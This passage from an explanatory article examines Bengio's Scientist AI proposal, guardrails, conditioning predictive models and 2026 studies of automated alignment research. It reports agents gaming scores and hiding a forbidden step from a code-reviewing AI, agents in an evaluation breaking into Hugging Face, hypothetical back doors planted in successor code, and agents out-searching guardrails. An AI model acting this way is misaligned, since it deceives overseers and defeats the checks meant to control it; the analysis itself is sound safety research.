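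One version of the rule ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. The risk estimate is the highest chance of harm among the theories kept. In the example, an α of 0.05 keeps the first two of the three theories, so the risk estimate is 0.01 and the guardrail still blocks the update. An α of 0.005 keeps all three, which raises the estimate to 0.5. An α of 0.2 keeps only the first, and the update passes.

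With probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate provably never falls below the true risk, provided that α is smaller than δ multiplied by the probability assigned to the true theory before any evidence came in. This condition is demanding. If the true theory started at one in a thousand and people want to be 95 percent sure (δ = 0.05), α has to be below 0.00005, so the guardrail must take even very improbable theories into account. The proof also assumes that the true theory is among those under consideration, so the guarantee doesn't apply when the predictor's set of theories leaves it out.

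Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a small simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 rounds and earned a reward each time, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent could learn which actions earned the most, and those were the dangerous ones. Over 10,000 games, the weighted average prevented every explosion when the limit was low, but explosions became frequent when the limit was higher. With a very small α, the cautious rule rejected nearly every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. It rejected hardly any when α was near 1, and at values in between it did slightly better or slightly worse than the weighted average. The cautious rule, though provable, therefore had no clear practical advantage over the weighted average, at least in a game with about a thousand possible theories, all of which the computer could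 check.

The risk allowed for each action also adds up over many actions. According to a calculation in the 2024 paper, an agent whose every action carries a 10 percent chance of explosion has a 93 percent chance of blowing up within 25 rounds. With a limit of one in a thousand, an agent that took a thousand independent actions right at the limit would still have about a 63 percent chance of causing harm. Companies already run agents that take many actions a day, so for catastrophic harms the limit would have to be very low, and the predictor would have to estimate very small probabilities accurately.

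The 2025 paper says more research is needed to find out whether the guardrail could make an arbitrary powerful agent safe, especially one that hides its goals. According to the paper, stronger guarantees would probably require limits on how people build the agent, and it suggests starting with "a Scientist AI turned into an agent". The guardrail would then be a bridge to an agent built from the predictor, a plan that Bengio's group took up in earnest in 2026. The guardrail can't be an end state because it must be at least as intelligent as the agent it checks, so people would need a better predictor for every new generation of agents. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Bengio, calls the guardrail "a sort of stopgap solution".

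### Researching safe superintelligence

The third proposed use is safety research. Researchers would ask Scientist AI whether it is possible to build an assuredly safe superintelligent agent, or whether something fundamental rules it out as computing power grows. If it is possible, they would ask how. They could also ask whether the assurances would be firm or only probabilistic, and which experiments would settle the matter.

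Proponents of Scientist AI think a predictor would be better than an agent for safety research because people could trust its answers. An agent with different goals from its makers might help them build a successor that served its own goals, for instance by supplying code with a hidden back door. A separate, difficult question is how researchers would get useful safety research out of a system that only estimates probabilities.

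The paper then gives a reason to build a superintelligence before these questions are answered. People may need a safe superintelligent agent "to defend humanity against a rogue system". That threat might come from hostile people who turn a non-agentic AI into an agent, or from a country that uses an uncontrolled superintelligence to threaten others. Scientist AI is clearly a bridge in this plan, because its purpose is to help people build the last system the plan names, a superintelligent agent.

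Their reasoning relies on the claim Carlsmith calls "Need SI-agent to stop SI-agent". If strong defences and well-enforced treaties could hold off a rogue superintelligence, nobody would need to build a good one. They don't argue for the claim at length, and they hedge it with "may", but without it their reasons for caution would favour stopping at the predictor.

The paper doesn't pursue one possible answer to the first of the two questions, which is that no superintelligent agent can be made reliably safe. If Scientist AI reported this, people would learn that it could not serve as a bridge to safe superintelligent agents. They would have to rely permanently on predictors, guardrails and treaties, which would make Scientist AI part of an end state. This possibility is a reason for a government to fund the research, since either answer would be useful if people could believe it.

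The 2025 Scientist AI proposal describes both an end state and a bridge, with the emphasis varying by venue. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* closes with the hope that people will work on "generalist AI systems that are not fully-formed agents", which sounds like an end state. The online post announcing the paper introduces the same system as one "that aims to be the foundation for safe superintelligence". Two months later, in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that agents were dangerous but that there might be "a path towards building agents that will be safe", starting with a different kind of AI.

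Many readers nevertheless came away with only the predictor part of the proposal. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio accepted part of the blame. He said that his presentations had concentrated on predictors without hidden goals, and that the way he had communicated this "could have been better", since the world wants and is building agents.

### Goals inside the predictor

All three uses fail if the predictor has goals of its own. The Scientist AI paper lists several ways this might happen. Even a system that only answers questions has some influence on the world, because people act on its answers. If developers rewarded it for long-run accuracy, it could do better by making the world more predictable. Forecasts can also make themselves true. Suppose a forecast that one candidate will win an election would persuade enough voters to back that candidate, and a forecast for the rival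 would work the same way. Either forecast would then be correct, and the system would in effect pick the winner.

The Scientist AI proposal includes three safeguards. First, the training goal would be fixed in advance and the data would not change in response to the system's answers, so the system could not improve its score by acting on the outside world. Second, users could ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which removes the incentive to influence readers. Such a forecast is a little less accurate for the real world, where people do read it, but the difference should be small for most scientific questions. Third, the system would refuse questions that start from an impossible assumption. The probability of something given an impossible event is zero divided by zero, so any answer would count as correct, and a hidden agent could choose whichever answer suited it.

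According to the Scientist AI proposal, a theory with a hidden agenda is also unlikely to survive. The agenda would take extra bits to write down, and ten extra bits reduce a theory's starting probability by a factor of 1,024. Planning a takeover would also use up computation that the network needs for its predictions, making them worse. The argument works against agendas that don't help the theory explain the data. It applies less to knowledge of how agents behave, which improves predictions because the world is full of people pursuing goals. Scientist AI is meant to understand deception well enough to recognise it in others.

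One commenter on the online announcement liked the direction of the work but thought it distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. The commenter argued that a program trained only to grade chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays its top-rated move. A powerful enough system that forms theories about the world is also likely to form some about itself, and a model that learns to predict liars might come to see itself as one. When several world models fit the evidence, each with a consistent set of answers, a superintelligent system might choose between them without anyone noticing. The commenter thought that most of the proposed safeguards would help at first but fail once the system had superhuman abilities.

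A respondent, who stressed that the paper represented Bengio's views, offered a different defence. The respondent argued that agency is more likely to appear when the training signal depends more on results in the world, when those results count over a longer period, and when the feedback is tighter. A system trained over years to raise a company's share price would almost certainly be a powerful agent. A system trained only on whether its answers are right, regardless of their effects, is less likely to be an agent, though it could still become one by accident, since nobody understands these systems well enough to rule that out.

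The commenter agreed that there was a scale and that the proposals moved systems towards the safe end of it. A third participant pointed out that goal-directed training may be the more efficient way to reach a given ability, such as curing cancer. Developers of non-agentic systems would then need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra power might bring back some of the agency. Nobody in the discussion knew how large that effect would be, and it would take experiments to find out.

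*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is harsher, arguing that Bengio has not thought through what would happen if his project succeeded and that the system would run into the same alignment failures as agents do. It also sees a philosophical difficulty in requiring an AI to predict the world without being able to model itself. This difficulty is a real problem for a guardrail, because to judge whether an action is dangerous, the predictor may need to consider how the agent would try to get around the guardrail, which is the predictor itself.

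The scale is the more convincing of the two pictures. It supports the claim that Scientist AI would be safer than an agent of equal ability, but not the paper's description of the system as "safe by design". For science and for checking agents, a large reduction in risk may be enough to make the system worthwhile. Safety research is a riskier use, because researchers would rely on the system's predictions about whether a superintelligence is safe to switch on, and a predictor with a hidden goal could do the most damage there.

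### Users who turn it into an agent

Scientist AI could be dangerous without a hidden goal, because a user can supply one. "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" describes how a user could ask Scientist AI what somebody would do to reach a certain goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. If a program does the asking and carries out the answers, the user has built an agent. People have already turned language models into agents in much the same way. Some users might build an agent this way by accident. Others could skip the loop and ask for a weapon design or a propaganda campaign.

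The paper's main technical safeguard is a second copy of Scientist AI that screens the first. It estimates whether a question or its answer poses an unacceptable risk and withholds the answer if so. This protects a system that runs on its developer's computers, but someone who stole the system, or built another from the published research, could leave out the second copy. The paper therefore also calls for tight security around Scientist AI and for laws on its use.

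One reader claimed that the distinction between predictors and agents collapses, because any system whose advice people act on is an agent. The respondent's reply was more careful than the paper's own discussion. A powerful agent is worrying because it chooses its outputs to bring about a result, so if people change how they react, it changes its outputs. A predictor that reports the truth gives the same answer whatever people intend to do with it, so they stay in control, because they can change the result by reacting differently. This seems right for advice that a person reads and weighs up. Another participant then asked about a robot whose owner asks the predictor what code to install and installs whatever comes back. The robot is an agent even if the answer is truthful. The discussion did not resolve this case, which is the one that matters commercially.

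### Developers who never install the guardrail

A guardrail does nothing about the agents of people who don't use it. The paper acknowledges this, mentioning governments and companies that might accept the risk for military or economic gain, and a few people who would be glad to see AI replace humanity. It also discusses the misuse of Scientist AI, including its conversion into an agent. It says that "none of these risks can be mitigated by technical solutions alone" and calls for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties.

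A good guardrail could make such laws easier to pass. A rule that every powerful agent must have one would restrict companies much less than a ban on agents, because they could still sell them. Compliance would also be harder to check than under a ban. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but would have to look inside a running system to see whether the guardrail is on, what limit the operator has set and whether the predictor is as intelligent as the agent it watches. Operators would be tempted to raise the limit whenever it cost them money, and the simulated game shows how quickly a guardrail stops protecting anybody once the limit is too high.

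The paper states that regulations and treaties "can reduce these risks but cannot remove them entirely". It then turns to a safe superintelligent agent, rather than the predictor or the guardrail, as the final defence against developers who refuse to cooperate. Nobody yet knows how to build such an agent, and Scientist AI might show that it is impossible.

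## Getting alignment research from a predictor or from agents

Scientist AI could be a bridge to superintelligent agents only if it helped people do alignment research, the work of finding out how to make an AI reliably do what its designers intend. The 2025 proposal leaves open how researchers would get much of that work from a system that only reports probabilities. One possible way is to use a language model that has learned only to continue text. Such a model is a predictor in a looser sense, since it estimates which words come next rather than whether a statement is true, but it can write an entire paper. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* how people might get alignment research from such a model without making it an agent. Evan Hubinger began the work at MIRI and finished it at Anthropic, one of the companies that now use agents for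 alignment research.

### Asking for a paper that nobody has written

The 2023 plan starts with a very capable language model trained only to predict text. Hubinger and colleagues assume that it predicts well because it has learned how the world produces text. They compare its training data to a camera's picture. Events happen, people write about some of them, and a program collects some of that writing from the internet. Given the start of a document, the model estimates the circumstances in which someone would have written it and uses them to predict what comes next.

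A prompt therefore works as evidence about the world. If it shows a researcher starting a project and then the first lines of a report from a year later, the model has to estimate what the researcher did during that year to continue the report. Evidence about a later date also changes estimates about earlier dates. For example, if people find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it is almost certainly in the ground today. Researchers could describe circumstances in which good alignment research is likely, give the opening of a paper written in those circumstances, and let the model write the rest.

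The prompt can contain only what the "camera" could have recorded, so researchers can include a title page claiming that a paper solves alignment but can't specify that the paper actually does. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, which is what most real articles under that title would say. When they added the name of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, it wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to contain a full solution. The second document was more confident, but the experiment couldn't show that it was better.

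Researchers would also have to specify that they want a real document, because a post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" might be an April Fools' joke. They could add that the post was still up on several other days, that specialists had analysed it in detail, and that well-known researchers had endorsed it with cryptographic signatures.

Future dates are harder, because the GPT-3.5 models seemed to treat text from the future as fiction. One of them often rejected newspaper articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, although it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They suggest attaching the true date and web address to every training document, so that researchers could later ask for a page from a reliable site with a future date.

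### When the likeliest author is a dangerous AI

Hubinger and colleagues expect that the better the paper a prompt asks for, the more likely a predictive model is to conclude that an AI wrote it, and that AI might have written it to mislead its readers. Chess has already changed in this way. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 was most likely played by two exceptional people, but by 2022 it was almost certainly the work of a computer. If the model predicted a hostile author, it would continue the paper as a hostile AI would, even though it had no hostile aim itself. This could do harm even if the model weren't superintelligent, just as a human researcher doing their best to imitate a malicious superintelligence would be a bad person to take advice from.

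Bayes' rule shows how quickly the danger grows. Suppose the predictor gives a probability q to a hostile superintelligence already existing in secret, and people working without one would produce what the prompt describes with probability p. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such an AI could fake whatever the prompt describes. The probability that it is behind the document is then

q / (q + (1 − q) × p)

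The following figures are illustrative and set q at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance that people alone would produce what the prompt describes (p) | Probability that a hostile AI is behind it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 50 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 99 percent |

If the event described in the question is less likely than the secret AI, the answer probably comes from the AI. The most obvious question, which asks for a complete solution to alignment within a year, is one of the most dangerous because such a solution is very unlikely.

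Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the method is fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to appear anyway, but dangerous if they are likely to. Without a remedy, they argue, it would work only in worlds that were already going to be safe, so it would not reduce the overall risk.

### Remedies

The main remedy is to ask about worlds with little AI in them. The prompt might include news reports of a disaster that destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, or of a long collapse in AI funding. In the most extreme example, a nuclear war sets civilisation back but enough alignment researchers survive to continue their work for many years. Predicting even a world this bad can be useful, because the predicted researchers only have to find an answer, which people in the real world can then use. This is also a reason to prefer them to real researchers, who would have to find the answer and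 put it into practice while others raced ahead.

These reports can make it less likely that someone builds a dangerous AI later, but they can't rule out one that already exists in secret. Each report is also unlikely, so adding it reduces the margin in the table.

A company could lower q by training the model only on older text, from a time when a secret superintelligence was much less plausible. The company would lose a lot of training data, and researchers could ask only about the years up to the present. Alternatively, the company could remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model would learn never to predict an AI author. This fails if the filter misses some AI text, and a hostile superintelligence could also get around the filter by persuading people to write what it wanted.

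Researchers could raise p by asking for less. They might divide a large problem into many short projects, each of which a human team could plausibly finish, and run them side by side. They couldn't safely feed the results of one project into the next, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is even less likely than a year's worth that takes a year. The risk also adds up across projects. If each answer has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from a hostile AI, researchers should expect about one such answer in every thousand. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest making increasingly ambitious requests and stopping when the answers no longer improve, since going further would add danger without adding ability.

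They are less hopeful about other remedies. Researchers could ask the predictor about a world in which every company builds AI by a safer method, so that any AI author would probably be trustworthy. But they would first need to know such a method, and then they could use it directly. Researchers could also accept only proofs that a program can check, but most of the results people want from alignment research can't yet be stated in that form.

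Hubinger and colleagues describe a problem they call anthropic capture. A future AI might run many simulations of the predictor in order to influence it. If the predictor gives much weight to the possibility that its training data comes from such a simulation, it may predict whatever that AI would want it to see next. No prompt solves this problem, because every prompt could also occur inside the simulation. Hubinger and colleagues think researchers would need tools for inspecting the model's internal workings, to confirm that it treats its data as the product of one particular process in the physical world.

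All of this assumes that the model is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues think it is easier to train a model to predict than to care about people's preferences, because a model that already understands the world needs very little extra information to aim at the next word. They were much less sure that a model remains a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a company trains it further to produce answers that people rate highly. RLHF might only select which author the model predicts, or it might turn the model into an agent that seeks high ratings, in which case careful prompts offer no protection.

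### How long the method would last

Hubinger and colleagues hoped to get safe answers on any task that a group of highly capable people could complete under perfect conditions within a reasonable period, for which they suggest five years. Asking for anything harder practically guarantees that the predicted author is an AI, so they conclude that the approach can't be scaled up indefinitely. They hoped that the first AI systems able to transform the world would fall below this limit, and that people could use those systems to align the more powerful ones that came next.

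That makes the plan a bridge. The authors expected very little time to ask a predictor for a full solution to alignment once it could write one, because other researchers could use the same kind of model to build more capable AI. A competitor with an equally good model might use it carelessly. Even a member of the careful team might ask about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity and get a manipulative answer. Armies and terrorists could ask for weapon designs from a predicted war.

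Asking for more from the predictor reduces the risk that somebody else causes a catastrophe first, but it increases the risk that the predictor produces what a hostile AI would write. According to a model that Hubinger and colleagues take from earlier work, asking about a luckier world can be better than hoping that ours is lucky, provided that the predictor assigns a probability well below one half to a secret superintelligence. They wanted to start early with modest requests, such as having a model write what a particular researcher would on their best days, which could already be very useful if sustained over a long period.

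### What has changed since 2023

Hubinger and colleagues reported small tests and listed experiments still to be done, but they didn't test whether a model under these precautions could produce new alignment research. Developments in AI since then have made two of their assumptions harder to rely on.

First, they believed that models got most of their abilities from learning to predict text, and that later training mostly directed those abilities. Companies now also train models at length to complete tasks, the kind of training the authors feared might produce an agent. A company that wanted to follow the 2023 plan would probably have to use a model from an earlier stage of training, without whatever ability the later stage had added.

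Second, AIs now write a great deal of text and do some useful research. It would be reasonable for a predictor trained on text from 2026 to attribute an excellent paper to an AI, so researchers would need older or filtered data more than before. But older data contains less information about the AI systems that people now want to make safe.

If Scientist AI worked, it could help researchers distinguish papers that solve a problem from papers that only claim to. Researchers could judge a proposal without having to imagine its author, but someone would still have to come up with the proposals.

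### The agents' results in 2026

The companies plan to let agents do a growing share of the research on how to align later systems. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, described a version of this plan in 2022. Hubinger and colleagues pointed to his proposal as a natural early use of predictors as well. In the essay *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith calls automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety.

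In August 2026, researchers from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, published encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a way to train that fault out of a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a method and described it in writing before seeing any results. It then had about half an hour of training on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the outcome, and the agents could see one another's scores before trying again.

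The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes. If the untrained model scores 60 percent on a test and the trained one scores 80, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this score over three to five tests, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents.

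For all ten faults, the agents' highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In nearly all cases, they also worked in conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the fault.

The study also compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and because the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as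 a direct contest. More surprisingly, agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

Another experiment came closer to what the companies plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had already received some alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the model's score on an audit of the ten faults to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full training. Because Sonnet 5 was working to raise the audit score, the result is evidence about those ten faults but doesn't show how the model would behave in other respects.

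Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score. Others wrote training data that copied the format of the tests, or hid a forbidden step from the AI that reviewed their code. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But the 2.4 percent figure includes only the cheating that the monitoring found, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

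*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 on a different kind of task, with much worse results. Agents investigated the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, further credit for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

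The agents did all the engineering without help. They started in directions similar to the original authors' own, but tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget for the model unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times and never received an acceptance. Many reviews raised problems that the human graders later found too, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

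Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Still, the same model did very well in Anthropic's experiment, where the agents got automatic feedback on their progress after every attempt, and very badly in the NeurIPS experiment, where they had to judge their progress themselves. Alignment research includes many questions for which nobody has written a program that can give this feedback.

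OpenAI's latest claim fits this pattern. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this number measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' work. All these figures are the company's own, and it used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded.

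### Letting an untrusted AI design its successor

Bengio objects to this plan, arguing that people shouldn't let an AI they can't trust design the next one, because it could hide a back door in its successor's code. The successor would be more capable, so people would have less chance of noticing the back door. If the successor then helped to design another system, the fault could spread through every later generation.

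In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training while it tightened its controls. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation scored them. That aim is worrying in a system that might one day help design the tests for its successor.

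Supporters of the companies' plan can reply that agents are available now. Nobody has yet built a Scientist AI that can match them, and other developers won't wait for one. OpenAI's figures show how hard it is to gain time by holding back a single system. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power for models of that class fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. If a company refused to use agents for alignment research, its other teams might well use the same computers to make agents more capable.

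Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* offers a way to test both positions. He argues that whether we can do so depends largely on whether people can evaluate the research. He is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. If AI can safely do that work, people can get a huge amount of it done and use the results to help automate the rest.

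This weakens Bengio's objection where good tests exist. If a training method reduces deception on tests that the agent has never seen, it matters less whether the agent meant well. But a back door wouldn't show up in any test that didn't trigger it, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have no target to work toward when a fault is new or rare. Experiments can therefore make the known effects of an untrusted researcher's work safe to use, but they don't show that the work has no other effects.

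Carlsmith's argument also exposes the weak point in the companies' plan, the step from research that people can check to research that they can't. The agents in the NeurIPS study made poor judgments even when given honest criticism. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that agents could mislead people at this step without intending to. Much alignment research lacks clear criteria for success, and people are unreliable judges of such work. Agents might therefore produce a convincing but wrong assessment that a system is safe, and the company might release the system in good faith.

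A predictor would have the same difficulty, because somebody would still have to decide whether a predicted paper was right. Hubinger and colleagues note that nobody can compare the predicted work of imaginary researchers with the real thing. A true predictor would not deliberately sabotage the research, but it could still make ordinary errors, and under the 2023 plan it could also answer as a hostile AI would. Bengio's kind of predictor would be more useful because it is supposed to help judge the research, but only if its probabilities are reliable on the same hard questions.

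The time available matters to both sides. A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that making AI more capable may be easier to automate than making it safe. Developers can measure capability by objective results such as revenue and can recover from a failed attempt, whereas alignment depends on human judgment and one failure may be final. Chen and colleagues partly share this worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some dangerous faults may appear only in agents that work for days, so progress on alignment could fall behind progress on capability.

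If that is right, the fact that we already have agents is a weaker argument for using them than it sounds, because the same agents speed up the work that makes alignment urgent. Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely but could fail in many ways. OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

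## Scientist AI in 2026: building an agent from the predictor

In 2026 Bengio partly answered the objection that agents are already available by planning an agent of his own. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported that when he launched LawZero in June 2025, he called it a false choice to say that people need agents to get the rewards of AI. By 16 April 2026, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, the predictor had become the first stage of a longer programme. LawZero would turn it into a guardrail, then use the same principles to design an "agentic Scientist AI" that Bengio expects to have the same kind of safety guarantees.

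The 2025 paper mentioned such an agent in passing, but in the interview it was the main aim. Bengio told Wiblin he had become more optimistic, mostly because about eight months of mathematical work had turned his intuitions into precise conditions.

### How a predictor can choose actions

An agent needs a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Bengio gets one from the predictor, which estimates the probability that each possible action will achieve the user's goal and also meet a safety goal. A program then carries out the action with the highest probability. Critics of the 2025 proposal had warned that users could turn the predictor into an agent in much this way. When Wiblin raised the point, Bengio agreed that his agent would work like that, but he thinks the right training can preserve the predictor's safety.

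LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the "scaffold", the program that questions the predictor, as separate code that people can audit, unlike the network itself. The scaffold puts the user's request into a form the predictor can answer, asks a further question about harm, and compares the answer with a limit. Bengio thinks society should set the limit for each kind of harm.

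Suppose a shop's website has crashed and the owner asks the agent to get it running again within an hour. The figures are illustrative, and the limit on harm is 0.001.

| Action | Chance that it works | Chance of harm | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 0.60 | 0.0001 | allows it |
| Install the supplier's software patch | 0.85 | 0.0005 | allows it |
| Switch off the login system | 0.97 | 0.05 | blocks it |

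The agent installs the patch. Without the limit, it would have switched off the login system, which has about a 92 percent chance of working without harm if success and harm are independent, compared with about 85 percent for the patch. An agent that maximised this combined probability would therefore accept a 5 percent chance of exposing customers' data, even if every estimate were right.

The network would learn which actions work from records of what agents did and what happened next. Companies usually rely on reinforcement learning instead. Bengio strongly objects to that method, and once showed a meeting of specialists a slide reading "Reinforcement learning is evil." His network would treat the records as data to explain, whether they came from any agent or from events that no agent caused. For now, it would need further training to learn from its own new experience.

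### Why choosing is harder than checking

A guardrail that checks another system's action needs one accurate estimate of harm, but an agent searching for the best action needs one for every candidate, and a single bad estimate may be enough to make it choose a harmful action. If the predictor had wrongly put the harm of switching off the login system at 0.0002, that action would have been within the limit, and the agent would have chosen it because it was the most likely to work.

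The risk grows quickly with the number of actions. Suppose the predictor underestimates the harm of one action in 10,000, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one such error in n actions is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. The last column of this table shows the same calculation for a predictor that makes this error once in a million actions.

| Actions searched | Error rate 1 in 10,000 | Error rate 1 in 1,000,000 |
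|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 percent | 0.0001 percent |
| 100 | 1 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 10,000 | 63 percent | 1 percent |
| 1,000,000 | almost certain | 63 percent |

An agent that picked at random among 10,000 actions would choose a wrongly scored one about once in 10,000 tries, but if the wrongly scored actions always looked best for the user's goal, it would choose one 63 percent of the time. Real agents would fall between these two rates, but breaking a rule is often the quickest way to get something done, so an agent searching for the best action may well pick wrongly scored ones more often than chance. Long tasks add to the problem, because an agent that considers 100 actions at each of 100 steps also relies on 10,000 estimates.

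Bengio calls this over-optimisation and compares it to jailbreaking, in which people find prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A policy much smarter than its guardrail could find the situations where the guardrail is wrong. He accepts that neural networks will always make mistakes, and he considers a fully adversarial contest between policy and guardrail "hopeless".

One of his remedies is for the network to give a confidence interval with each probability, showing how far the estimate can be trusted. The scaffold would then reject any action whose harm estimate was unreliable. If this caught 99 of every 100 wrongly low estimates, the error rate would fall from the middle column of the table to the last one. A search among 10,000 actions would then be fairly safe, but a search among a million would be as risky as a search among 10,000 was without the remedy. The amount of searching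 therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the guardrail, and searching more is one way to make an agent better.

His other remedy is to use a single network as both agent and guardrail. Developers would ask it both which action to take and about harm. Because they control the training for both uses, they can keep the policy from favoring actions whose harm estimates are uncertain. By contrast, an agent that someone else trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps with records of what the guardrail had rejected, might learn the guardrail's loopholes.

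Only developers who build the agent and the guardrail together can use this remedy. LawZero's first product would monitor other companies' agents. LawZero doesn't control how those agents are trained, so they could still work against the guardrail. The 2025 proposal called for a guardrail at least as intelligent as the agent, but Bengio thought in 2026 that it would need less computing power because it specialises in assessing harm. He agreed that an agent could still outwit a much less intelligent guardrail.

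Using one network both to choose actions and to judge their safety also gives the two tasks the same blind spots. If the network has no theory in which the supplier's patch contains a back door, it will recommend the patch and rate it as harmless. Wiblin raised a related problem when he said Anthropic seemed to be using its Mythos model to monitor itself, although the company didn't fully trust it. He thought even a less intelligent Scientist AI would be useful there as an independent judge, and Bengio agreed. But an agentic Scientist AI would also be judging itself. Honesty would keep it from covering up for itself, but wouldn't supply a theory the network lacks. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests a broader arrangement, in which the predictor supervises an agentic scaffold and people connect it to independent verification and operational controls.

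### What the guarantee covers

In July, LawZero released the paper Bengio had promised on the mathematics for the predictor, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It sets two main requirements for training.

First, every training record must be marked either as a fact or as something that somebody said. Facts include direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems. As in the 2025 design, the system tries to explain why a claim was made, which requires estimating the probability that the claim is true. It learns the form of a factual statement from mathematics and computer programs, and users can then ask about politics or psychology in the same form. The paper treats this transfer to fields without verified answers as an assumption that experiments need to check.

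The other requirement, consequence invariance, is the 2025 safeguard that training must ignore the effects of the system's answers. Developers couldn't even choose between two versions by comparing how well they predicted after release. They may still add the observed effects of an answer to the data for a new training run, as they would any other observation.

The proof considers groups of possible predictors that fit the training data about equally well. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R × C. Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

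The result depends on whether R and C really are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious plan to cause harm would need many false answers that fit together, and a random network is very unlikely to produce them. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training signal points towards harm. These arguments are plausible, but they aren't measurements of a trained system. If some unnoticed feature of training made dangerous predictors a trillion times more common, the bound in the example would no longer exclude anything.

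The same paper also defines the guardrail's limit more carefully than the 2025 proposal did. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it gives none, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. If the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 without the answer and 1 in 100 with it, the odds rise about tenfold. A hurricane forecast would pass this test even though the hurricane will probably hurt people, because withholding the forecast would not protect them.

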